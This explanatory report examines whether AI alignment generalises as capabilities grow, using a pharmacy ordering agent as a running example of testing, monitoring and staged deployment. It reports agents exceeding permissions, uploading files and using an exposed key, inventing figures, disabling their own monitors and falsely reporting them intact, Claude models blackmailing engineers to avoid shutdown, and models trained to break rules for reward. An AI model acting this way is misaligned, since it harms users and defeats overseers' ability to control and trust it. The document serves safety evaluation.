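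Greater ability does not necessarily make a system safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of which outcomes are good. If the model of good outcomes is biased, improving the world model makes the system better at reaching the wrong outcomes. Shah and colleagues observed an agent doing worse this way than an incompetent one would have. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a guide that took a wrong order, it kept following and losing points, although it would have lost none by standing still.

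These agents were tiny and could not be told the goal in words, so we cannot infer from these results how often a language model would make such a mistake. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. Someone moving a model into an unfamiliar domain usually does not know which features always occurred together in its training.

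### The reverse argument

Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that judging is easier than doing and should therefore generalize further. Many results in computer science show that checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Small children know whether they like what is happening long before they can do much about it. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often consist of a single small layer added to a large model, which suggests that the large model already represents most of what it needs to judge. That would not be surprising, since people constantly write about their values and pretraining covers what they write. Judging is also easier than acting under uncertainty, because a judge can play safe by treating anything doubtful as bad.

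Byrnes reviews both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. The optimistic case is that a person can oppose making a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one. So if developers can give a model human preferences at all, those preferences already cover things that neither people nor the model can yet do.

Most of this shows that a model can know what people want. Soares's argument is about what guides the model's choices, and a model may recognise a breach and still commit it. Millidge concedes part of this, writing that it is not fully clear how to instil values in such systems and that a model trained against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors.

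Byrnes traces the disagreement to whether a motive such as helpfulness, once in place, will stay in place. The optimists assume it will. The pessimists doubt it will when a system keeps making discoveries, each of which changes its options and the terms in which it thinks. The optimistic argument works if a person reviews every new option and can say what they want done about it, but a system that works alone for months has nobody to do this. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects people to supervise less.

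A deployer can test part of this philosophical dispute by measuring how well the model behaves on unfamiliar tasks and whether its behavior gets worse as it works longer without anyone checking.

### Measuring both declines on the same tasks

The obvious test is to give a model both familiar and shifted tasks, and to record whether each attempt completed the task and whether it followed the rules. Separate benchmarks for ability and safety can't replace this test, because they shift different things by different amounts.

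Suppose the shift lowers ability from 90% to 70% and rule-keeping from 99% to 80%. If the two are independent, the share of tasks that the model completes while breaking a rule is

ability × (1 − rule-keeping),

which rises from 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% to 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%. Ability fell by 20 points and rule-keeping by 19, so a chart of the two would show similar declines. But failures at the job tripled, while breaches became twenty times as common. The 14% matters most in practice because those are the cases where the finished work looks fine.

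This calculation assumes independence only for convenience. With the same two scores, the true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if every breach happens in a failed attempt, to 20%, if every breach happens in a successful one. It would be near the bottom of that range for a confused model that fails and breaks rules together, and near the top for a model that breaks rules to get the job done. The tester should therefore directly count the attempts that both succeed and break a rule.

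The rules also have to be possible to follow, and breaking them has to offer some advantage, or a perfect score is weak evidence of safe conduct. A useful third measurement is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the action it took was allowed. If it answers correctly after breaking the rule, it had the judgement that Millidge describes but did not act on it. If it answers wrongly, the problem is at least partly a lack of ability.

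### An experiment that comes close

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, ran a test much like this one on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The tasks are simulated jobs with written rules, and a program checks every action. In one type of task, the model completes computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. It can always reach the required goal within the limit, but extra requests get more real work done, so the highest possible score requires breaking the rule.

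Shen trained one copy of the model on task reward alone. For another copy, the reward was

R = R_task − λ·I,

where I is 1 if the model broke any rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ was 1. The table shows how often each copy got through a task without breaking a rule.

| Test | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jobs under the same kind of limit | 73% | 25% | 92% |
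| Separate limits for each account | 66% | 19% | 84% |
| Approval evidence that goes out of date | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Out-of-date evidence plus changing permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Trained on software repair, tested on sharing out resources | 37% | 26% | 37% |

Safety training still worked when the size or wording of a limit changed. Shen also counts "profitable" violations, in which the model earned more than any honest strategy could. Across these changes, the penalised copy committed 1 profitable violation in 288 attempts, compared with 10 for the untrained model and 135 for the task-only copy. But counting only profitable violations understates the problem. When each account had its own limit, the penalised copy broke the rules in 15 of 96 attempts, and only 3 of those violations were profitable.

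The tasks with out-of-date evidence test a harder shift. The model prepares a product for release, and the owner then changes the checking rules or withdraws an approval, so the model has to obtain new evidence even though the product is fine. None of the training tasks involved this, but the penalised copy followed the rules 89% of the time.

The penalised copy did much worse when permissions and evidence changed together. It made 36 clean attempts out of 64, compared with 29 for the task-only copy and 27 for the untrained model, and differences of that size could be due to chance. In the last row, the penalty reduced profitable violations from 28 to 17 out of 62, but the untrained model had only 20 and broke rules as often overall as the penalised copy. In that test, the penalty mostly prevented the extra violations that training on task reward alone would have caused.

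Even describing the same job differently could affect how often a model kept the rules. Shen rewrote the out-of-date-evidence tasks for four settings without changing their structure. The penalised copy kept the rules in 88% of attempts in a warehouse and 83% in both finance and manufacturing, but only 46% in public services. The untrained model also did worst in public services, so the rules may have been harder to follow in that version.

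All three copies completed all the work on both kinds of release task. The share of tasks that the penalised copy did competently but in breach of the rules therefore rose from 8% on the familiar limit to 44% on the combined rules, with no detectable loss of ability. This fits Soares's prediction, but every copy scored 100%, so the work was too easy to show a decline in ability. Some breaches were probably mistakes, because keeping track of which approvals still count also takes skill. The untrained model's compliance also fell, from 73% to 42%, although it had no safety training of this kind to lose.

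### How training for one trait changes others

Shen's penalty targeted rule-breaking itself, but training can also change traits that developers did not mean to touch. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and others discovered by fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. The models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the models showed this wider misbehaviour only after the phrase, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

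Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, asked whether anyone can foresee such effects. They chose 24 propensities, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and willingness to help with harmful requests. They then raised each one in turn in three open models and measured what happened to the other 23. They used up to four methods on each model: instructions in the prompt, worked examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. Another model scored the answers. For a target trait A and another trait B, the spillover is

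S(A → B) = score on B after raising A − score on B before,

in standard deviations of the scores on B. The typical spillover was about a quarter as large as the change in the trait that the researchers were aiming at.

Fine-tuning had some unwelcome effects. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning a model to claim it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. Both effects appeared in all three models.

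Hunter and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare methods of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. The correlation is 1 if a method puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

| Way of predicting spillover from fine-tuning | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Run the same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Ask for the trait in the prompt instead | 0.58 |
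| Assume the average effect of training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Ask Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Use correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| Ask the model itself | 0.24 |

The best method is to train a different model on the dataset and observe the result. A developer can do this with a small model first, but a score of 0.71 still leaves many pairs in the wrong order. A frontier model that had read the definitions of all the traits did only half as well, and it predicted the direction correctly 64% of the time.

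The third row may be the most useful one for a deployer. Much of the spillover was similar whichever trait the researchers were training. Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests. The direction of this drift closely matched the difference between this model and its base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. Fine-tuning seems to have partly undone the developer's earlier work on the model's character. Even training examples designed to teach nothing in particular caused a small drift of this kind.

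Each training run was done only once. The tests measured single answers of at most 512 tokens, which may differ from what a model does over a long task. The recommendation to repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning still seems sound, including for a hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents.

### Whether reasoning training weakens safety

Most extrapolation of ability comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and Shen's task-only copy shows that this training can erode good conduct. On nine tasks where the original model had never broken a rule in 36 attempts, the trained copy did so in 32 of 36. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks gave a higher reward for breaking a rule, the model ended up committing violations that increased its reward in 47 of 48 attempts on one type of job. Its legitimate work also improved, so a developer watching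 only task scores would have seen an improvement.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports contrary evidence. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini to reason, using mathematics, code and question-answering tasks and no safety training. Its scores on nearly all of their conversational alignment tests improved as the reinforcement learning went on. The exception was blackmail, a scenario in which the model faces replacement and can threaten the person responsible.

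The training tasks help explain why these results differ. Shen built tasks that always rewarded breaking a rule, while OpenAI used a general mixture that presumably rewarded it less often. What the training rewards seems to matter more than whether it involves reasoning. That is only partly reassuring, because ordinary training data very probably contains some tasks that reward cheating, and Shen's results suggest that a minority of such tasks is enough to make conduct less safe. OpenAI's scores could also have risen because models that reason better are better at recognising when their conduct is being tested.

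A more hopeful possibility is to train models to reason about the rules themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of attempts, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical deliberation written out reduced it to 3%.

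Another set of training data resembled the test less closely. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself. According to Clauday, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that training on the resembling scenarios suppressed the behaviour being measured without reducing misalignment on separate audits. As with benchmark contamination, this leaves the developer with a good score that no longer means anything.

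This is the best evidence so far that good conduct can extrapolate, since giving advice and resisting temptation are quite different tasks. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Anthropic had already published a study describing the test, so these models' training data may have included descriptions of it. Perfect scores also leave no room to measure further improvement or rank the models.

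The rest of OpenAI's experiment tested another kind of alignment training, which carried over much less well. Before the reasoning training, one copy of the model read 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another read as many about AI systems behaving badly, and a third read neither. On multiple-choice questions close to those documents, the copies ranked as expected. In realistic conversations, the copies that had read about good and bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, all three were indistinguishable on average. Kutasov and colleagues saw a larger improvement from far less text, perhaps because their text showed how to reason through a decision, while OpenAI's documents mostly described decisions in fiction. This explanation is only a guess, because the two companies trained different models at different stages.

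Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show in miniature how reinforcement learning could leave conduct outside the training tasks to chance. They treat a model as a mixture of policies, or ways of behaving,

π(y | x) = Σ w_i·π_i(y | x),

where w_i is the chance that the model behaves in the i-th way when it answers prompt x with response y. If training changes only these weights, it drives the weight of every policy towards zero except those with the highest reward on the training tasks. Where several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that was already most common gains on the others. The reward never takes account of what any of them would do elsewhere.

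The researchers built such a model from Gemma 3 1B by training it to play two characters in equal parts. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused the same questions labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on label A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on label B from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the same questions under label A, so it had not forgotten the answers. Because the researchers created the split deliberately, the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

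There is strong evidence that reasoning training can damage conduct when tasks reward breaches, and good evidence that reasoning about rules improves conduct in written dilemmas. There is much less evidence about capable agents doing long, unfamiliar work, where both effects would matter most.

### Training graders on easy cases

Extrapolation might also help with supervision. People can't reliably check a 199-page proof or a month of an agent's actions, but they can check a short proof or an afternoon of actions. If a grader trained on those easy judgements stays accurate on harder cases, developers can use it to train and monitor models on work that people can't reliably check. Researchers call this easy-to-hard supervision, and it relies on Millidge's claim that the ability to judge work generalizes further than the ability to do it.

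Early results were mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 reached about the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, well above the weaker model. It gained far less at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like judging conduct. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Zhiqing Sun and colleagues limited human supervision to the three easier levels of the MATH benchmark. They trained graders on those levels and used them on the two harder ones. With a grader choosing among 1,024 solutions to each problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% on a 500-problem test.

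Mathematics is a favourable case for grading because experts agree on what counts as correct. Even so, the model grader in QED-Nano, which marked proofs to train a small model in 2026, needed a detailed marking scheme for every problem. Shen's experiment is the most recent evidence here on conduct. It trained the agent directly rather than training a separate grader, and used a program to judge violations of simple limits. What the agent learned carried over to rules that change during the work, but only weakly to several changing rules at once.

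A grader can also become less useful on hard problems even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose it accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones at every level of difficulty. If half the answers to easy problems are good, 95% of the answers it accepts are good. If only 5% of the answers to hard problems are good, half of the answers it accepts are bad. A developer who tested the grader only on easy problems would expect 5% of accepted answers to be bad.

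Training against the grader makes this problem worse, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, including its mistakes. The 5% error rate then applies only to answers from before training. Afterwards, a larger share of the bad answers may be ones the grader accepts. The developer therefore needs some hard cases with known answers that are kept out of training. For proofs, these can be problems that a formal checker has settled. For conduct, a tester can plant breaches in records of an agent's work and count how many the grader finds, starting with short records and simple rules, then moving to longer records and combinations of rules.

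## Estimating failures in a new domain and deciding on deployment

Suppose a hospital pharmacy tests an ordering agent and finds that it gets 6% of orders wrong. How much that matters depends partly on whether the errors repeat. If the agent always orders the wrong pack size for the same few drugs, the pharmacy can find the pattern and write a rule to catch those errors. If it gets different orders wrong each time, a rule won't help, but the pharmacy might catch errors by running the agent twice on each order and comparing the results.

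### Steady errors and scattered errors

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts and not from a steady bias. The measure comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who compute it in several ways. The easiest version to follow uses the Brier score, a squared distance between the model's answer and the right one. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the option the model chose and a 0 for every other option. If y is the right answer, f the answer on one attempt and f̄ the average over many attempts, then

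mean of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + mean of ‖f − f̄‖².

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the bias (strictly, its square), which measures how far the average answer is from the right one. The last term is the variance, which measures how much single attempts differ from that average. Then

error-incoherence = variance / (bias + variance).

The table applies this to a question with three options, where A is right.

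| Chance of answering A, B and C | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The last two models look similar on this measure. But a vote over many attempts would correct the errors of the model that most often answers A, and would make the one that most often answers B wrong nearly every time. Anyone who plans to use a vote should also check which answer each model gives most often.

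Averaging the answers from E attempts divides the variance by E but doesn't change the bias. For the model in the middle row, averaging ten attempts would cut the total error from 1.2 to about 0.61. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this 1/E reduction in variance on o4-mini, with groups of up to 32 attempts. An agent usually can't average its actions. For example, it can't place ten orders and keep the average, but it can draft several orders and place one only if the drafts agree.

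### How incoherence changes with length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on software repair, and on questions about how an AI should behave, such as whether it would accept being switched off. They ran most questions at least 30 times, then grouped them by how much the model wrote on average. As the reasoning or chain of actions got longer, a larger share of the error came from inconsistency between attempts.

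Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the link between long reasoning and incoherence. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. However, telling models to think for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the extra budget gave them room to correct themselves.

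Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the results were noisy. In a toy task that trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

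That prediction drew sharp criticism. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the measure is a ratio, so it ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is 99.9% incoherent but hardly ever wrong. The post also reads most of the model-size results as showing that incoherence stays flat or falls as models grow. It objects that the small networks in the toy task were biased because they lacked ability, which has little to do with having the wrong goal. In replies collected under *Anthropic’s Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the researchers accepted that the word "incoherence" had misled people and revised their blog post, but they called the link between incoherence and length extremely robust.

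High incoherence is not evidence that a model's rare failures are accidents. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away models that deliberately deceive, and a researcher replied that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome. That is true only if the model does so on most attempts. Suppose an agent follows a rule with probability p and otherwise takes the same forbidden shortcut every time. The bias is then 2(1 − p)² and the variance 2p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. An agent that takes the shortcut on 5% of attempts has an incoherence of 0.95, even though all of its failures serve the same end. To find out whether rare failures are accidents, the tester has to compare them with one another.

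*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts are less consistent. A short argument can perhaps justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify any of them. If so, the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. The experiments don't rule this out. Under either explanation, it makes sense for a deployer to break long jobs into shorter ones with a check after each.

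### Errors made with confidence

Consistent errors are harder to notice because asking again produces the same answer. Many are hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. A model that reasons before answering might catch more of them.

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the answer depends on how the model was trained. They compared reasoning models with versions that had no reasoning training, or the nearest available equivalent, on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. The table shows one model for each kind of training.

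| Reasoning training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% to 28.5% | 76.8% to 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% to 5.9% | 64.1% to 58.5% |
| Imitation of a stronger model only | DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | 7.2% to 3.9% | 63.2% to 47.2% |

All four models with the full training improved on both sets. The rest mostly got worse, and the probabilities they gave their answers became a poorer guide to whether the answers were right. The models date from early 2025 or before. The scores are also a rough measure of hallucination, because they don't separate a false answer from an "I don't know". A tester in a new domain should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and check whether the model's most confident answers are right more often.

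Greater ability can also make confident errors larger. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked about 30 models to forecast how a quantity would develop, giving a range of values and not just a best guess. They scored each forecast with

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier score, in its yes-or-no form, over every possible threshold. The table shows how strongly forecast quality went together with general ability. A positive number means that abler models forecast better.

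| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated growth in a straight line, then a drop | +0.61 |
| Simulated epidemic, fast growth and then decline | −0.62 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation, 12 to 48 months ahead | −0.59 |

More capable models recognised accelerating growth and extended it further, so their forecasts had larger errors when the growth stopped. Merrill and colleagues chose the house-price and inflation series because the trend broke, which favours any forecaster that underestimates growth. But they used every measles season with adequate data from 1928 to 1962, and the more capable models did worse there too.

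The models often had relevant knowledge that their forecasts did not reflect. When asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. Telling the models what they were forecasting reversed the pattern for COVID-19 cases but made no difference for hyperinflation.

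Yes-or-no questions hide the size of a forecast's error. If the question is whether case counts will be above today's level, a forecast that is a million times too high is penalised no more than one that is slightly too high. An organisation that wants to use a model for planning should therefore test it on examples where a trend broke and score how far off its forecasts were.

### What a clean test can show

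Most safety tests of a promising model find few or no failures, a result that is easy to overinterpret. By the 3/N rule of thumb, 300 independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

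Repeated attempts at the same task may not count as separate trials. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. Each attempt adds some evidence if the model's errors are scattered across attempts. But if the model either always passes or always fails a given task, the tester has really run only ten trials, and the model could still fail as many as 26% of all such tasks. Testing in a new domain therefore needs many different tasks more than many attempts at each.

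The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the deployment, which is usually its weakest assumption in a new domain. Suppose the tests cover 95% of what users will ask, and the model never fails on that part but fails on 20% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then 1%, which again means 10,000 failures in a million uses. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal these failures.

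### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can partly avoid the need for enormous tests. A query that produces a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, and testers can estimate this chance by repeating the query many times or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the queries with the highest chances in a small test to predict how high the chances will get in a much larger deployment.

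Let p(n) be the probability of harm that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

−log p(n) = C · n^(−k),

and they fit C and k to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the worst query in a hundred triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in a thousand once in 1,000. With logarithms to base 10, the left side has gone from 4 to 3, so it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. The next values are 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The worst query in a million would then trigger the behaviour about 5% of the time, although nothing in the test came close to that.

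The method did fairly well on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When it used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider set of conditions, its forecasts for the worst query were too low about a third of the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), but only on multiple-choice questions. Their largest simulated deployments had 500,000 queries, far fewer than popular models receive every day.

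Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they do not study what happens when the two differ. This makes their method difficult to apply to a new domain. The pharmacy can use the worst query in a thousand office-supply orders to forecast the worst in a million such orders, but a drug recall or a national shortage may never come up in them, however many the tester collects. The pharmacy should therefore apply the method to queries from its own pilot and repeat it as the pilot grows. Jones and colleagues also suggest running it during deployment and using new queries to keep correcting the forecast.

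### Instructions read too broadly

The agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 show a kind of failure that tests can easily leave out. In many of them, an agent followed an instruction literally and ignored limits that any employee would have taken for granted.

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a user who asked an unreleased model for the names of all lakes above a certain size. The model found the right answer in a file on its own computer, but its instructions required a web citation, so it uploaded the file to the internet without asking in order to cite it. Another model couldn't find the earnings figures a user wanted for a California county. It used an access key that someone had left exposed, failed again, then invented the figures and presented them as coming from the requested source.

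In October, two agents weakened the monitoring that OpenAI uses to catch such behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, one agent had earlier been told not to send Slack messages and concluded that this also covered automatic security alerts. The other removed a safety monitor while copying existing code. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that the second agent removed the monitor to match a reference version and later falsely told the user that it was still there.

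OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, but that this may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish the job. The company is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they had not overlooked them. The false denial is also hard to explain as a misread instruction, though the agent may have lost track of what it had done.

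A controlled test could help decide between these explanations. The tester writes pairs of tasks in which the same over-broad reading would lead the agent to remove a monitor in one task and something harmless to remove, such as a formatting tool, in the other. If the agent is merely too literal, it should remove both about equally often. If it removes the monitor more often, its errors tend to reduce oversight, and voting across attempts will not remove that bias.

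The disclosures can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. OpenAI gives priority to incidents that show something new, so a common, familiar failure might never appear. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, has the same limitation. It classes 25 as involving both overreach and deception, but people are more likely to report a case that has both. These collections are more useful as a source of test tasks, because the pharmacy can ask what each incident would look like in its own work. For instance, an instruction to "match last month's order" might lead an agent to reorder a drug that a doctor has since withdrawn.

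### Comparing the domain with the tests

The deployer first compares the new domain with what the developer tested. For each way the two could differ, such as the subject, the number of steps, the tools, the rules and the time the agent works alone, the deployer records the range in both. If the tests used jobs of up to 20 steps and a pharmacy order can take 60, the developer's scores are weak evidence about the longer orders. The deployer then has to build its own test from local cases and score each attempt on whether the agent completed the work and whether it followed the rules.

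The comparison should also cover the reason for believing that the model is safe, because some reasons stop holding over time. For example, Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In its October 2026 review of the report, METR's best guess was that this was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and was not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

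The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm can be sound for the model tested, but it gets weaker with every gain in reasoning. If the pharmacy agent has a clean record because it couldn't work out how to bypass an approval, that record is weak evidence of how the next version will behave.

### Setting tolerable failure rates

Next, before seeing any results, the deployer decides how often it can accept each kind of failure, as a developer should with misuse thresholds. Suppose the pharmacy places 2,000 orders a month. It might accept a wrong pack size in one order in 100, because staff would notice it on delivery. It might accept an unapproved order for a controlled drug once in ten years, which is one order in 240,000.

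About 300 trials without a failure are enough to support the first limit. The second would take about 720,000, or thirty years' worth of orders. The pharmacy can't practically run enough trials to show that the agent is safe enough to order controlled drugs unsupervised, so it has to block such orders in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. Most serious failures are also impractical to rule out by testing, so restricting the agent's permissions usually matters more than another round of tests.

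In deployment decisions, better performance should not make up for worse conduct. OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October but shelved on 28 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

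This model might well have passed on a single score that averaged task success and conduct. Persistence and overreach are also closely related, since an agent that never gives up will eventually try something its user would have refused. The decision seems right based on what OpenAI has said. But these accounts don't give the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't check how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the threshold beforehand.

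### Limiting what the agent can do

Software should enforce the important limits, because the agent can misread instructions. The pharmacy can give the agent an account that cannot order controlled drugs, cap its daily spending, and require a person to approve anything that is hard to undo. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions or its monitor. The agent that OpenAI caught in October could not have removed the monitor if it had been unable to edit the monitoring code, however it interpreted its instructions.

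A new domain also brings documents with their own instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had orders to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A supplier's order form or a hospital's old procedures could create the same conflict, so the deployer should state whose instructions take priority and test cases in which they conflict. The example also shows that an enforced limit may hold only because the model is not persistent enough to break it, so testers need to test the limits again with each new model.

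People who approve an agent's work also miss errors. If an agent gets 1% of orders wrong and a pharmacist catches nine in ten of those errors, one order in 1,000 still goes out wrong. The pharmacist will probably catch a smaller share of the confident errors, which look like correct orders, and may stop reading carefully after a few hundred correct ones. Adding some deliberately wrong orders to the queue would measure how often the pharmacist misses errors.

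### Releasing in stages

The safest first stage is for the agent to draft orders while people continue to place them. This adds little work and provides results from the domain itself, which the developer's tests lacked. After 300 different drafts without an error, the pharmacy can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If it then lets the agent place 1,000 low-value orders, it should be prepared for up to about ten errors. Each stage can be larger than the last as the upper bound on the error rate falls, provided that the orders stay similar. Results from a quiet month don't show how the agent would handle a shortage, so the pharmacy should also test it on records of past emergencies before widening its access.

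OpenAI faced this kind of deployment decision with the long-running model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture. It first gave the model to a limited number of its own staff. Within weeks they saw failures that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long jobs, and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

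The sequence is worth copying because the failures were found while few people depended on the model. The replay is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a new domain, though, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to those same failures, making it an in-distribution test. It showed that the monitor could catch known problems, but a new domain will produce others. OpenAI also reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that result partly depends on what its monitor can detect.

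### Monitoring and withdrawal

A monitor that misses some failures makes a clean record worth less. If it notices a share d of them, then N uses without an alarm show only that the failure rate is below about

3 / (d · N).

With 300 uses and a monitor that notices half of all failures, the bound is 2% rather than 1%. The deployer can estimate d, the share of failures the monitor notices, by planting breaches and counting how many it catches. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers building on its models, warns that the company's own monitoring can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

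The monitor should also review each job as a whole. In one OpenAI example, each of an agent's actions looked acceptable on its own, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. Similarly, the pharmacy's agent could split a large purchase into several small ones, each below the approval limit.

Detecting a failure does little good unless someone acts on it. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model, which was supposed to work offline during training, reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later. The pharmacy should work out how many orders its agent could place between an alarm and a shutdown, and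 cap the agent's speed if the number is too high.

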